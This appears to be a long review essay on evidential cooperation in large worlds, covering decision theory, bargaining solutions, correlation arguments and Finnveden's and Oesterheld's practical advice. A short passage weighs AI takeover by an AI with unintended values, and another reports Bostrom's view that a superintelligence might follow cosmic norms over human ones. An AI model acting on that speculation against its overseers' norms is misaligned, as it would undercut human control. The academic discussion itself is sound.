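The weights that seem fair may also depend on what the agents know when they choose them. In one of Oesterheld's examples, two correlated agents will each press one of two buttons on a machine tomorrow. One button sends the presser some cake, and the other sends her partner 20% more cake. One agent likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite taste. The machine makes only one flavour, and they don't yet know which.

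Suppose each flavour is equally likely, a portion is worth 2 to someone who prefers that flavour and 1 to someone who doesn't, and the smaller delivery is one portion. If each sends cake to themselves, each has an expected value of 1.5. If each sends it to their partner, each has an expected value of 1.8. If they agree today to send all of it to whoever prefers the flavour, that person will get 2.2 portions, worth 4.4. Each then has an expected value of 2.2, so they should choose this policy today. If the flavour turns out to be vanilla, the strawberry lover gets nothing and will wish they had weighted her tastes more heavily, but if she is updateless, she will still press the button.

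Harsanyi took this further and imagined choosing the weights from an original position, in which you don't know who you will be. In the illustration with A and B, you would have a 90% chance of holding A and a 10% chance of holding B. Your expected utility is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 if nobody cooperates, 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 2.7 = 0.54 if everyone switches, and 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 if everyone works for A. So from this position you would choose to give B no weight.

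An agent who already knows that she holds B may well refuse, since abandoning all your values because you might have had different ones goes much further than sticking to a plan after an unlucky coin toss. Treutlein lets agents take their own values into account and requires each to expect to gain, given her beliefs. He thinks this applies to updateless agents too, since even they start with some beliefs about whether a trade will benefit them. Oesterheld expects the weights to rarely shift much in practice, because an agent would need to know a great deal about the whole multiverse to work out that a compromise was bad for her.

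### Help without reciprocity

In ordinary cooperation, you help people who can help you back, or who might tell others that you did. Evidential cooperation doesn't require either, because the agents you help don't have to be the ones whose choices are correlated with yours.

Oesterheld illustrates this with a ladder of players, each of whom can keep $2 or give $5 to the players below her. In the simplest version, each can give only to the next player down. Players can't repay the person above them, and they don't know their own positions. If the ladder has 100 rungs and the players all reason alike, a player who gives has a 99% chance that someone above her gives too, so she expects $4.95. If she keeps the $2, so do the others, and she gets only $2.

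Cooperation works less well if the players know their positions on the ladder. The player at the top has nobody above her, so she keeps her $2. The second player can foresee this and keeps hers, and so on down the ladder. Updateless players would avoid this. Oesterheld also makes the odd suggestion that rational players lower down might do better by not thinking about the top of the ladder.

The ladder could stand for differences in power. Suppose your civilisation finds a much weaker one, whose resources it could easily take. If you don't know whether a stronger civilisation will find you, and if its leaders reason as you do, sparing the weaker one is evidence that they will spare you.

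Knowledge and values can also make help one-sided. Oesterheld's character Luca thinks that nothing in a computable universe could be conscious, so he doesn't care what happens in one. Reasoners in such universes may still care about what happens in his, so he can help them but get nothing in return. He still has a reason to help, because other agents may be able to benefit his values without getting anything back.

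Oesterheld allows one exclusion: cooperators need not help agents who don't cooperate on these grounds at all. Every cooperator knows that this rule will never be applied against her. Any narrower rule has the problem Dennis had in the donation game, because if you look for rules that exclude others, they will probably look for rules that exclude you. Cooperators also gain nothing by only appearing to cooperate, since distant agents can't see the appearance, and pretending is evidence that they pretend too.

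The exclusion is a matter of degree, since correlations vary in strength. If two agents make the same choice 80% of the time, whether that choice is to help or not, each should help only if the other gains more than 5/3 of what the helper gives up. That seems to favour helping the agents most like you. Oesterheld leaves open whether this would split cooperators into clusters. Such a split would undermine the claim that they should all pursue the same sum.

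### A bargain that nobody negotiates

Treutlein thinks that cooperators should choose an outcome first and derive the weights from it afterwards. He treats the choice as a bargaining problem, in which the players must agree on an outcome or fall back on a default. His preferred answer is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains over the default:

(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂) × … × (xₙ − dₙ)

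Here xᵢ is what player i gets and dᵢ is what she would get by default. Rescaling a player's utilities doesn't change which outcome the rule selects, so we don't need to compare one player's units with another's. If at least one outcome is better than the default for everyone, the rule selects such an outcome.

In the illustration, the product is (0.3 − 0.9s) × (2.7s − 0.1), which is largest when s = 5/27. Treutlein also considers a version that raises each type's gain to the power of its prior probability, so more common types count for more. The table compares these with the other rules. All the B agents switch in every row except the first.

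| Rule | Share of A agents who switch | Units per agent for A | Units per agent for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Equal weight for each value system | 1 | 0.30 | 2.70 |
| Equal weight for each agent | 0 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Equal gains | 1/9 | 1.10 | 0.30 |
| Nash solution | 5/27 | 1.03 | 0.50 |
| Nash solution, weighted by numbers | 1/15 | 1.14 | 0.18 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 7/27 | 0.97 | 0.70 |

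The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Treutlein thinks this is unfair to agents who share a goal. If two players with the same values and a third with different values divide a surplus, the solution gives half to each set of values, whereas the unweighted Nash solution gives two thirds to the pair's values.

The agents don't actually bargain. Treutlein hopes that the Nash solution is a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without communicating because it stands out. It follows from a few plausible axioms, and several models of real negotiation also lead to it. He adds that searches for it turn up more than ten times as many papers as searches for its rival, but concedes that this may be partly because it came first and Nash is famous. The paper counts are fair evidence about human economists, but very weak evidence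 about other agents.

He also admits that the reasoning is somewhat circular. To work out what your choice indicates about another agent, you have to guess how she will respond to reasoning like yours, while she is making the same guess about you. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft, said this was related to his doubts that ECL has practical implications for humans.

### What uncertainty does to the gains

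Cooperators would not know who the other cooperators are. In Treutlein's model, each agent has a type, which consists of her values and her opportunities, and she knows only her own. Her expected utility is

EU(t) = u(t, t) + (n − 1) × Σ P(t′ | t) × u(t′, t)

where n is the number of agents, u(t′, t) is what an agent of type t′ produces for type t, and P(t′ | t) is the probability that an agent of type t gives to any other agent's being of type t′. When n is large, what she produces for herself hardly matters. The main cost of cooperating is that all the other agents of her type stop working for her values too.

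Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium to describe what such agents might do. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's act is the best response to the others' choices, which the player treats as fixed, so here everyone serves their own values. In a dependency equilibrium, each player's act is best given what it indicates about the others' choices.

One of his examples has two equally common types. Cooperating produces 2 units for each type, and defecting produces 3 for the agent's own type and nothing for the other. Suppose everyone makes the same choice. With one other player, cooperating is worth 2 + 2 = 4 and defecting is worth 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5, so both players defect. With ten other players, cooperating is worth 2 + 20 = 22 and defecting is worth 3 + 15 = 18, so cooperation can be an equilibrium.

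Treutlein proves that any outcome every type likes at least as much as the Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. In the example with A and B, these outcomes include every s from 1/27 to 1/3, but also the outcome in which neither cooperates. The theorem therefore shows that evidential reasoners could consistently cooperate, but it gives no reason to expect that they will, or to expect any particular terms.

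The gains can also shrink quickly if agents think most others share their values. Suppose there are two types of agent, and utility is the square root of the resources that go towards a goal. If each agent thinks half of the others are of the other type, trade raises her expected utility by 41%. The gain falls to 5% if she thinks a quarter are, and to 0.6% if she thinks a tenth are. Stuart Armstrong had earlier called this a "double decrease". The less likely you think the other type is, the less its help is worth to you, and its members have the same reason to offer you less.

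With logarithmic utility and a billion units of resources, the figures are about 93%, 30% and 9%. These percentages depend on where the utility scale starts, but the gains always shrink much more slowly in this case. All of this assumes that the agents assign the same probabilities to the types before each learns her own type. Treutlein says that dropping this assumption might break the analysis altogether.

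### Uneven correlations

So far, the illustration has assumed that an agent's choice is equally good evidence about everyone. Suppose instead that if you accept the deal, the probability of accepting rises only k times as much for agents who don't share your values as for agents who do. An A agent then gains by accepting if s is less than k/3, and a B agent gains if s is more than 1/(27k).

If k is 1/2, s has to be between 2/27 and 1/6. If k is 1/3 or less, no value of s benefits both sides. The proportions of A and B agents don't affect this cut-off, which depends only on how much more each agent can do for the other side than for her own, here three times as much. If each could do 100 times as much, as the suffering reducer can, k would only need to be above 1/100. With enough agents, whether both sides can benefit depends on how much weaker the correlations are between agents with different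 values.

### Breakaway groups and default points

A group of cooperators might do better by leaving and making a separate agreement. Suppose Alice and Bob can each make 1 unit for themselves or 3 for anyone else, and Carol can make nothing for anybody. By default, Alice and Bob get 1 each. The Nash solution gives everyone a gain of 4/3, so Alice and Bob end up with 7/3 each. But if they leave Carol out and help only each other, they get 3 each.

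An agreement is coalitionally stable if no group can make all its members better off by leaving. Treutlein shows that the Nash solution sometimes fails this test. If each agent's utility is the sum of the utility it gets from each place, some stable agreement always exists, provided that agents considering leaving expect the worst response from the rest, short of threats. If the rest would instead go back to serving their own values, there may be no stable agreement that everyone prefers to the default, because cooperation between two agents can harm a third.

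Oesterheld's argument that we should help those who can't help us may not apply to Carol. On his view, if Alice and Bob exclude Carol, that is evidence that stronger agents will exclude them. This gives them a reason to keep her in the agreement only if they think there might be stronger agents whose decisions are correlated with theirs. If they know there are none, she has nothing to offer them, even indirectly.

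The choice of default matters just as much. The obvious candidate is the outcome in which everyone serves her own values, but since nobody negotiates, it isn't clear what would count as a failed negotiation. If A and B measured their gains from zero, as though nobody would produce anything without a deal, the Nash solution would have two thirds of the A agents switch. A would then get 0.6 units per agent, less than the 0.9 it would get without cooperation.

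Another candidate is the threat point, where each player picks the default that will most improve her bargaining position. Treutlein shows this can lead to a worse outcome than if everyone served her own values. He thinks coercion should be irrelevant when nobody makes explicit threats. But if hypothetical bargaining is relevant to what these agents should do, hypothetical threats might be too, and he leaves the question open.

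### Universes that specialise

The gains in the examples so far come mostly from diminishing returns or from opportunities that happen to arise. Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Universes can specialize*, argues that differences in what universes are good at producing are a more important source. Suppose we want widgets, and our universe can make either 1 widget or 10 diamonds from a given amount of resources. In another universe, where people want diamonds, the same amount makes either 10 widgets or 1 diamond. If each universe makes what the other wants, there will be 10 widgets and 10 diamonds, instead of the 1 of each there would be if each made what it wanted itself.

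Stein-Perlman concludes that if acausal cooperation works, our universe will mostly be full of whatever it is comparatively best at making for the multiverse. An advanced civilisation would simulate other universes to learn what the cooperators there value and to ensure that it cooperates only with those who cooperate. This approach restores some of the reciprocity that Oesterheld does without, and is closer to acausal trade, in which agents reach and enforce agreements by simulating one another. Stein-Perlman doesn't think the difference matters much here.

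Stein-Perlman acknowledges that the comparison with a market is imperfect. Agents who all maximise one weighted sum don't need prices or credit. The agents in each universe produce whatever adds most to the sum.

Of the experts Stein-Perlman consulted, Anthony DiGiovanni thought that people working on acausal trade already accepted something like this as a starting point. Emery Cooper found it plausible that universes with different physical laws should specialise a great deal. But she also expected compromise goods to be important, because many value systems concern groups of complex minds and are partly compatible. A happy, just and artistic society might satisfy several of them at once. Stein-Perlman doubts there is much room for such compromises between rigid goals, such as maximising paperclips and maximising happiness.

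Readers raised more basic objections. One asked how anybody benefits from goods that are made in another universe and can't be sent here. Stein-Perlman replied that the argument applies only to those who care what exists elsewhere. Another suggested that most minds might end up with similar values, and Stein-Perlman agreed that trading would then be pointless.

A third reader argued that what other universes produce is fixed regardless of what we do, so we only lose by making things we don't want. This is the dominance argument again, and Stein-Perlman gave essentially the FDT reply. The reader then argued that societies that sacrifice their own interests for distant ones would be very rare. That alone would not defeat the proposal, because agents who never cooperate behave the same way whatever we do, so they don't affect which of our options is better. It would be more damaging if cooperation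 were rare specifically among agents whose values differ from ours.

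## Do we know whose decisions are correlated with ours, and what those agents value?

When you decide to help agents with other values, you should expect more help from them but less from agents who share your values. Whether you gain depends partly on which group your decision gives you more evidence about.

### What has to outweigh what

Take your correlation with another agent to be the number of percentage points by which your cooperating raises the probability that she cooperates. In a large universe, your own sacrifice is negligible, so cooperating pays when

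(number of agents with other values) × (correlation with them) × (benefit each gives your values)

is greater than

(number who share your values) × (correlation with them) × (cost each bears).

Suppose there are a million agents of each kind, and each can give up 1 unit of what she values to produce 3 units of what the other kind values. If your correlation is 20 percentage points with your own kind and 10 with the other, cooperating produces 300,000 units of what you value and gives up 200,000. If your correlation with the other kind is only 5 points, cooperating produces 150,000 units and still gives up 200,000. As with A and B, cooperating is a net gain only if your correlation with the other kind is more than a third of your correlation with your own.

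A larger universe doesn't change this, because it multiplies both the gains and the losses. In the donation game, adding players brought the necessary correlation down towards zero, but each player cared only about her own bank account, so she counted only her own $5 cost. When others share your values, their sacrifices count too, and size helps only until your own sacrifice is negligible by comparison. With payoffs of 20 and 10 points, cooperation is worthwhile only if there are more than eight agents of each kind, and with 20 and 5 points it isn't worthwhile however many there are.

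The other side has to gain too. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden imagines that Alice wants paperclips and Bob, in another part of the universe, wants staples. With the same resources, Alice can make either one paperclip or six staples, while Bob can make one of either. Suppose Alice makes six staples instead of one paperclip, and Bob makes k paperclips instead of k staples. If the correlation between them is 10 points and there are no other agents, Alice gains only if k is more than 10 and Bob only if it is less than 0.6, so they can't cooperate. Now suppose there are vast and equal numbers of Alices and Bobs, and the correlation within each group is 20 points. Alice then needs k to be more than 2 and Bob needs it to be less than 3, so any k between 2 and 3 works for both.

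If there were twice as many Alices as Bobs, k would have to be between 4 and 6. As with A and B, their relative numbers don't affect whether a deal exists, provided both sides agree about them. But they may disagree, because, as Finnveden points out, each agent can take her own existence as evidence that her kind is common. If both sides think their own kind is twice as common as the other, Alice will insist on more than 4 paperclips and Bob will offer fewer than 1.5.

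### Do people who decide alike also value alike?

Agents generally resemble those who share their values more than those who don't, so Finnveden expects correlations between groups with different values to be weaker than correlations within them. There could be exceptions. Someone who follows EDT might think that few of her contemporaries do but that many future AIs will, and so expect her choice to be better evidence of what the AIs will choose than of what her contemporaries will. But the AIs would then have the same reason to think that their choices are weak evidence of what people like her choose, and the deal has to benefit them too.

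The main dispute about whether ECL matters in practice is over how much weaker the correlations are. In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, Buhler (2025) accepts in theory that we should cooperate, but argues that this shouldn't change which problems anyone works on. To act differently because of ECL, you would need to be correlated with agents who have other values, find out what those values are and how common each one is, and work out how to serve them. He recommends assuming that carrying on as you were serves the compromise goal at least as well as anything else you could do, and he finds none of the arguments against this assumption convincing.

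Buhler thinks that two agents' decisions are correlated only if the agents are very similar. They need compatible decision theories and compatible evidence, and they must process that evidence in much the same way. Your own reaction to an argument may depend on your mood or on who is presenting it, so even you might reach a different conclusion tomorrow. An agent with a completely different history would match you only by a rare coincidence, much as unrelated species occasionally evolve to look the same. Animals that look and behave exactly alike are usually related. By analogy, Buhler expects that most agents who decide as you do will have similar origins and therefore similar values, and that you won't be able to predict what the rest value.

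The point about moods supports this argument less than it seems to. If moods made every correlation ten times weaker, so that 20 and 10 points became 2 and 1, both sides of the condition would shrink equally and cooperation would still be worthwhile. Exact copies are an exception, because they share your moods. If moods wiped out almost every other correlation, your choice would mostly be evidence about your copies, who already want what you want. The argument depends on the claim that whatever makes agents decide alike also makes them value the same things. This is easy to miss because Buhler treats correlation as all or nothing to keep the discussion simple. He also says that he put his views more strongly than he held them, and that DiGiovanni makes the same case better.

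DiGiovanni's scepticism mainly concerns humans and early AIs, but he thinks it probably applies to advanced superintelligences too. In a note on the piece, he wrote that it "basically holds up", though he no longer considers the subject especially important.

There are some reasons to expect an agent's values to affect whether it cooperates. Gloor (2018), in *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (MSR is multiverse-wide superrationality), lists ways potential cooperators may differ. Someone whose aims conflict with what most people want may spend more time thinking about cooperation, and so discover the idea earlier. Someone who would have to abandon years of work has more to lose by accepting it. Unlike people with obscure values, people with simple, widely understood values can expect others to know how to help them. If agents accept or reject the argument for cooperating partly for reasons like these,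 those with the same values will tend to make the same decision.

In contrast, Oesterheld argues that being good at reasoning about means doesn't commit an agent to any particular ends, so agents who reason as we do can have different values. This makes it likely that such agents exist somewhere in a large enough universe. But we would still need to know how strongly we are correlated with them compared with agents who share our values, because the condition depends on that comparison. Buhler suggests that even if very few of the agents correlated with us have other values, the gains might be large if there are enough agents in total. This doesn't work if there are few because our correlation with agents who have other values is weak, since the losses from agents who share our values then grow as fast as the gains.

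This dispute is at least partly empirical. One could test whether people who respond alike to Newcomb's problem, or to the case for ECL, also have similar values. If their responses had little to do with their values, that would count against Buhler and DiGiovanni, although evidence about humans would be a weak guide to minds that evolved elsewhere.

### What counts as the same choice?

Agents in different worlds have different options, so it can be unclear which of their acts correspond. For example, if you pay for a hospital, there may be no obvious counterpart for someone whose world has no disease.

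One way around this is to say that the agents share a procedure for choosing. In Finnveden's proposal, each agent looks for a joint plan that assigns acts to everyone and that leaves each of them expecting to do better by following the procedure than by serving her own values. In his example, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can transfer any amount to Alice. If each thinks that following the procedure makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it, both expect to gain from any transfer between $2 and $2.50. A transfer of $2.33 gives each an expected gain of about 17 cents, which seems a natural place to settle. Alice's decision to follow the procedure is evidence that Bob will too, even though they end up doing different things.

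Finnveden admits that this is easiest to defend if the agents know one another's beliefs, but in practice they would have to guess. We could only follow the procedure roughly, and a more sophisticated agent might replace it with something quite different. Our attempt would then be little evidence of what she does. Agents might also look for a procedure that suits them better.

Nguyen and Aldred (2024), in *ECL potential objections and FAQ*, appeal to a still more abstract choice. An agent can commit to doing her best from now on for the combined values of the agents she cooperates with. They think that this commitment is natural, and that agents everywhere are in much the same position when they consider it, however different their later options are. They mention unpublished work arguing that these differences make ECL irrelevant, but their best guess is that they don't.

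An intention doesn't bind your future self. Suppose you make the commitment today, and in ten years you can do something that is good for many other values but bad for yours. You will then have to decide again, knowing much more about your situation, and your decision may be evidence only about agents in situations like that one. If so, keeping your word won't be evidence that everyone who made the commitment keeps theirs. You could try to change your values now, perhaps by spending your time among people with different ones. But that choice is more unusual, so fewer agents will be making a similar one, and it might be hard to undo if you later found a mistake in the argument. An agent that could reliably bind itself would avoid most of this problem.

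An agent can also be wrong about which procedure she is following, which Gloor calls "superrationalizing". Suppose your values are popular, and you decide to support whatever benefits the most value systems, without thinking much about the rest. You hope that agents elsewhere will use the same crude method, because that would suit you. But you accepted this method because your values are popular, and people with unpopular values don't share that reason. This is a less obvious version of Dennis's mistake in the donation game.

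People with unpopular values can make the opposite mistake. They might put all their effort into popular causes, reasoning that if they are conscientious about the common good, others will be too, and will notice chances to help unpopular values. But if they never look for such chances themselves, they have no reason to expect that others will.

### Estimates that nobody can check

On EDT, the strength of the correlation between your decision and a stranger's is determined by the probabilities you assign to her actions if you cooperate and if you don't. You can only do one of these, so even if you could find out what she did, you would learn nothing about what you should have expected had you chosen differently.

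This may prevent cooperation even between very capable agents. Two AI systems might be able to read each other's programs but not run them to the end, because each program is as complex as the other. Each system would then rely on rules of thumb to guess what programs do. It can correct those rules when they predict an output that the program doesn't produce, but it can't check their predictions about what would have followed from an output that never occurred. So the two systems could agree about every mathematical fact that either has checked and still disagree about how their decisions are correlated.

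Suppose one system considers publicly committing to cooperate but doesn't, because it predicts that the other would react badly. The other system thinks it would have cooperated in return. Since the commitment is never made, neither prediction is tested, and both systems could go on missing such opportunities indefinitely. Talking might not help them much. If one announces that it will cooperate on hearing a certain word, the other still has to judge what the announcement indicates about the first system's behavior.

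Disagreements like this can rule out a deal that would otherwise be possible. In the example with paperclips and staples, suppose Alice thinks her correlation with the Bobs is half as strong as her correlation with the other Alices, while Bob thinks his correlation with the Alices is a tenth as strong as his correlation with the other Bobs. If there are as many Alices as Bobs, Alice needs k to be more than 2 and Bob needs it to be less than 0.6.

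Any sensible method of estimating correlations will show that an exact copy's decisions match yours. The worry applies to agents who are only partly alike, and how serious it is depends on whether good reasoners come to estimate such correlations in the same way. They might, if a fairly small set of methods turned out to be best for predicting what complicated programs do. Systems that could observe each other might also test their predictions by occasionally acting at random, though this could disrupt cooperation that was already working. We could learn more about whether advanced reasoners would converge, but more data won't settle the conceptual question of whether there is a correct answer for them to converge on when an estimate is conditional on something that never happens.

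### What might distant agents want?

To help distant agents whose decisions are correlated with yours, you need some idea of what they want. Oesterheld claims to have only weak evidence about this, and thinks the best places to look are evolutionary psychology and the study of cultural evolution. If natural selection shapes minds elsewhere, it may give many of them similar concerns, such as for their offspring or the members of their group. Cultures that compete and copy from one another may also change in similar ways on different planets. Oesterheld also looks at what humans value about distant places, and in particular at the values of humans who are sympathetic to superrationality.

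All of this evidence comes from one planet. Buhler would object that even much better evidence would concern the wrong population, because the agents correlated with you may not have the same values as evolved beings in general, or cooperators in general. Leaving out the agents who share your values doesn't solve the problem, because the rest are still an unusual selection. Each came to decide as you do by one of a few unlikely routes, and he sees no reason why agents with different values should be equally likely to take those routes.

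Nguyen and Aldred are more hopeful. They think that even if we can cooperate only with a narrow set of agents, those agents' values might be roughly typical of all evolved civilisations and their digital descendants. This disagreement is empirical, but neither side can sample the values of these agents to settle it. Stein-Perlman describes advanced civilisations that would learn other agents' values through simulation, but Buhler doubts that anyone could do this accurately enough to justify using resources that could serve their own goals.

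It can also be unclear whose values you should try to learn. Because agents have different information, your choice could be evidence about what another agent will do even if her choice gives her no evidence about yours. Nguyen and Aldred imagine that Alice has acausal influence over Bob, Bob over Charlie, and Charlie over Alice. They tentatively conclude that Alice should help Charlie rather than Bob. If each helps the person who influences them, then Bob helps Alice, and Alice makes this more likely by following the rule herself. If each instead helped the person they influence, Alice would depend on Charlie for help, and her choice tells her nothing about what he will do.

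Uncertainty about distant agents' values doesn't by itself justify ignoring them. Oesterheld considers the objection that it does, and admits that it seems impractical to work out whether the compromise goal favours, for instance, mass surveillance or the death penalty. But if you think a value is fairly likely to be common among your correlated agents, it should get some weight, just as a fairly likely storm should affect your travel plans. And if you ignore other values because you are unsure about them, that is evidence that agents elsewhere are ignoring yours for the same reason.

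Uncertainty about what distant agents value reduces the expected gain from cooperating with them. Suppose an act produces 10 units for another value system if you have understood it correctly and destroys 10 if you haven't. If you are right 60% of the time, the expected benefit is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 units. Distant agents have the same trouble understanding your values, so each of their attempts to help you also has an expected benefit of only 2 units. If your correlation with them is half as strong as with your own kind, and the two groups are equally numerous, an attempt to help them is worth making only if it sacrifices less than 1 unit of what you value.

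For this reason, Gloor recommends rules of thumb over detailed estimates of the compromise goal. One is to help the values of other cooperators considerably when you can do so with little sacrifice, and not to harm them for small gains. He thinks this rule is unlikely to go wrong, though it is vague and would capture only a small part of the possible gains. It might also neglect values that are rare or difficult to serve, since people following a simple rule may not notice when they are well placed to serve those values.

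He also considers cooperating mainly with value systems you know from experience. If you do, agents in civilisations full of values you have never imagined may be more likely to cooperate with the value systems they know. This approach doesn't require you to guess what aliens want. However, you benefit only if some of those civilisations include people with values like yours, living among correlated agents who are familiar with those values.

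### Being clueless about distant effects

The arithmetic so far requires a probability for each possibility. A more radical objection is that you can't assign probabilities to the effects of your choice on a multiverse, and so can't say whether those effects are good or bad on balance. At best, you might be able to give a range of expected values from very bad to very good.

A commenter on *ECL potential objections and FAQ* argues that this kind of uncertainty is "infectious". Suppose you are 90% confident that you have no acausal influence, in which case an act has an expected value of 10^20. If you do have acausal influence, the act's expected value is somewhere between −5 × 10^50 and 10^51, and you can't narrow it down. The overall expected value is then between about −5 × 10^49 and 10^50, so your fairly clear estimate of the local effects makes no practical difference. This argument compares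 decision theories on the same scale as the evidentialist's wager, which relies on acausal effects being large enough to outweigh local ones. If they are, your uncertainty about them also outweighs what you know about local effects.

Nguyen and Aldred reply that the problem isn't specific to ECL. If the world is large and acausal influence is real, your choices have unpredictable distant effects whether you try to cooperate or ignore the subject and work on, say, farm animal welfare. This is a fair reply to someone who wants to reject ECL and carry on as before, but it shows only that ECL is no worse off than other projects, which doesn't give anyone a reason to cooperate. They also discuss a wager in the opposite direction, which says that if you would be clueless in a large world, you might as well act as though the world were small. They are uncomfortable with this wager and suspect that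 anyone who always bet on not being clueless would have to make many more such bets.

Some acts can be worth doing even if we don't know how strong the correlations are. Suppose there are as many strangers as agents of your own kind, and you know only that your correlation with strangers is between a hundredth and a half of your correlation with your own kind. Giving up 1 unit for every 3 that others receive could then be a net gain or a net loss, but giving up 1 for every 1,000 is a net gain anywhere in that range. This supports Gloor's advice to help others when doing so requires little sacrifice.

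If you are clueless about whether an act benefits distant agents at all, and its effect on them could be anything from −1,000 to 1,000, you can't conclude anything from how small a sacrifice it requires of you. Under a rule called maximality, you may choose any option unless some other option is better on every probability assignment you consider reasonable. Both cooperating and not cooperating would then be permissible. Critics think we should reject the rule because it seems to permit almost anything. DiGiovanni replies that this follows only if you apply nothing but maximality to an act's total consequences, and that you can still rule out obviously evil acts on other grounds. Better evidence about distant agents might narrow the range, but it can't resolve the dispute about how to choose rationally when the range still includes both good and bad outcomes.

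## What has this reasoning been used to recommend?

Oesterheld and Finnveden have both drawn practical advice from ECL despite these difficulties. Researchers have also begun testing how AI models reason about the same problems, partly because future AI systems may have much more influence than we do over how much our civilisation cooperates with distant agents.

### Advice for people alive now

In 2017 Oesterheld recommended promoting causal cooperation, moral pluralism, moral reflection and sound decision theory in future AI systems. Causal cooperation is ordinary cooperation between parties who can affect one another. Two groups that fight over resources waste effort that could have served either group's values. If the agents correlated with us include some who hold each group's values, a truce serves a compromise goal that includes both sets of values better than fighting does.

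The case for pluralism is strongest when returns diminish. Suppose a society has 100 units of resources, and each of two value systems gains the square root of the amount spent on it. Spending everything on one produces 10 units of value, while an even split produces 2 × √50 ≈ 14.1. Moral reflection could help even agents whose values we can't guess, if they would prefer the future to be shaped by carefully considered values rather than first impressions. The advice about AI is based on the possibility that a very capable system might find out far more than we can about what distant agents want, but would have no acausal reason to help them if it followed CDT.

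Finnveden's 2023 list is longer and includes rough estimates of how much each item matters. He calls it speculative and isn't particularly confident in any single claim. The list is for people with "universe-wide values", who would care mostly about distant worlds if their actions made enough difference there.

He suggests that such people should worry less about which universe-wide values win a struggle for influence and put more effort into things that all sides want. He accepts the argument but doubts that it affects many real decisions. The competition between AI companies, or between the United States and China, isn't mainly about values of this kind.

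Finnveden thinks the argument is more useful when applied to people who want to fill the future with good lives and people who want above all to prevent suffering. Both groups include people who have thought about ECL in similar ways. He estimates that his decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about people who don't share his values as about people who do, so he thinks he should give the others' values at least 10% of the weight of his own. At exactly 10%, he should give up 1 unit of what he values whenever that gives them more than 10 units of what they value.

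The argument might also favour reducing suffering in particular. Some people think a good future needs many specifically human things, whereas suffering is bad whoever experiences it. Far more aliens might then share their concern about suffering than their hopes for the future. In Finnveden's example, ten times as many agents share the concern, but their correlation with us is half as strong, which makes reducing suffering five times as valuable as before (10 × 0.5).

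Finnveden also concludes that ECL makes preventing human extinction slightly less important. If humanity died out, aliens might settle part of the space we would have used, and ECL gives us some reason to care about their values. Finnveden would be surprised if a random alien's values deserved more than half the weight of our own. If they deserved exactly half, and aliens would reach 40% of the space, extinction would still lose 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 80% of the value at stake. Even if aliens reached all of the space, the loss would be 50%.

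A similar argument applies to a takeover by an AI with values its makers didn't intend, since distant AIs might share those values. Finnveden finds this more doubtful, because an AI's mind and circumstances probably differ from ours more than an alien's do. He thinks the effect is small in any case. The same people divide their attention between extinction and AI takeover, so the two adjustments partly cancel out.

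His largest estimate is for work to make such an AI treat alien civilisations better if it does take over. He thinks ECL could plausibly make this work 1.5 to 10 times as valuable.

### What we would recommend anyway

Much of this advice has ordinary reasons behind it. Conflict wastes resources, and a society that reflects on its values is less likely to entrench a mistake. Finnveden says we already knew it was important to build a healthy and philosophically competent civilisation. Someone who accepts Buhler's view that ECL shouldn't change anyone's priorities could still follow most of Oesterheld's advice.

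ECL makes more difference when the ordinary reasons to cooperate don't apply, for example when a group could take everything from a weaker one without fearing retaliation. Finnveden's more unusual conclusions, such as giving weight to alien values we don't share, depend on ECL and on his estimates of correlations, which nobody can check.

### Bostrom's cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) makes a more ambitious proposal than compromise among correlated agents. He argues that the preferences or agreements of a "cosmic host" may give rise to norms that we ought to follow. The host is whoever has the most influence at the largest scale, which might be advanced civilisations, the makers of a simulation we live in, or gods. Bostrom concludes that we may have moral and prudential reasons to build a superintelligence that is a "good cosmic citizen",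 and that it may be wrong to insist that human norms prevail in every case.

ECL is one explanation of how such norms could form between civilisations that never meet. *What can we say about the cosmic host?* (March 2026), by the LessWrong user kanad, examines the proposal and describes ECL as the most speculative of the possible routes, because very different civilisations may not share a decision theory. Other routes involve direct contact, or influence over regions that a civilisation doesn't control.

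The proposal also assumes that the host's members can coordinate, have stable preferences about distant places, and want things that a superintelligence could discover. kanad lists several kinds of advanced civilisation that might not take part, including some that hide and some that shut down for billions of years until the universe is cold enough for efficient computing. Deferring to the host's norms is also of little practical use until we know what they are. Bostrom has suggested that we could at least avoid harming things here that the host is likely to care about, but that requires guessing at distant values, much as ECL does.

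### Funding and research

The Center on Long-Term Risk, where some of the work on ECL took place, says in its *Overview* of that work that the subject is not currently one of its research priorities. Some of the same researchers have turned to AI systems. In 2025 Chi Nguyen, who co-wrote the ECL objections and FAQ, sought money on the funding site Manifund for a project with Emery Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld. Nguyen lists five donations that add up to $80,050.

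The project's first aim was to make AI systems reason better about decision theory and to reduce any accidental leaning towards CDT. The team argues that an AI following CDT would be worse at cooperating and easier to exploit. Some of their reasons don't involve distant worlds. For example, a model that advises millions of people should account for what would happen if every copy of it gave the same advice. A shortcut that saves one driver ten minutes may cause a traffic jam if every copy recommends it.

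They also think the work is urgent because an early leaning toward one decision theory could last. An agent that follows CDT will want its successors to reason in much the same way, so greater intelligence might not correct the mistake. People who know little about decision theory may adopt whatever views their AI systems express.

In a later progress update, Nguyen reported that the team was concentrating on "conceptual reasoning", or reasoning about questions, such as those in philosophy, for which we have no answer key. They had built a dataset to measure it and were developing an AI critic that could write good objections to an argument. This work could help with many subjects, and its value doesn't depend on whether ECL is right.

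### How models answer the puzzles

Oesterheld, Cooper, Nguyen and colleagues published a dataset of Newcomb-like questions in 2024. Some questions have agreed answers and test capability by asking what EDT or CDT would recommend. Others test attitudes by asking what the model itself would do. According to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, the main result was that more capable models were more likely to take one box. The post's own result was that major models from early 2026 took one box, smoked in the smoking lesion problem, and gave the "thirder" answer in the Sleeping Beauty problem.

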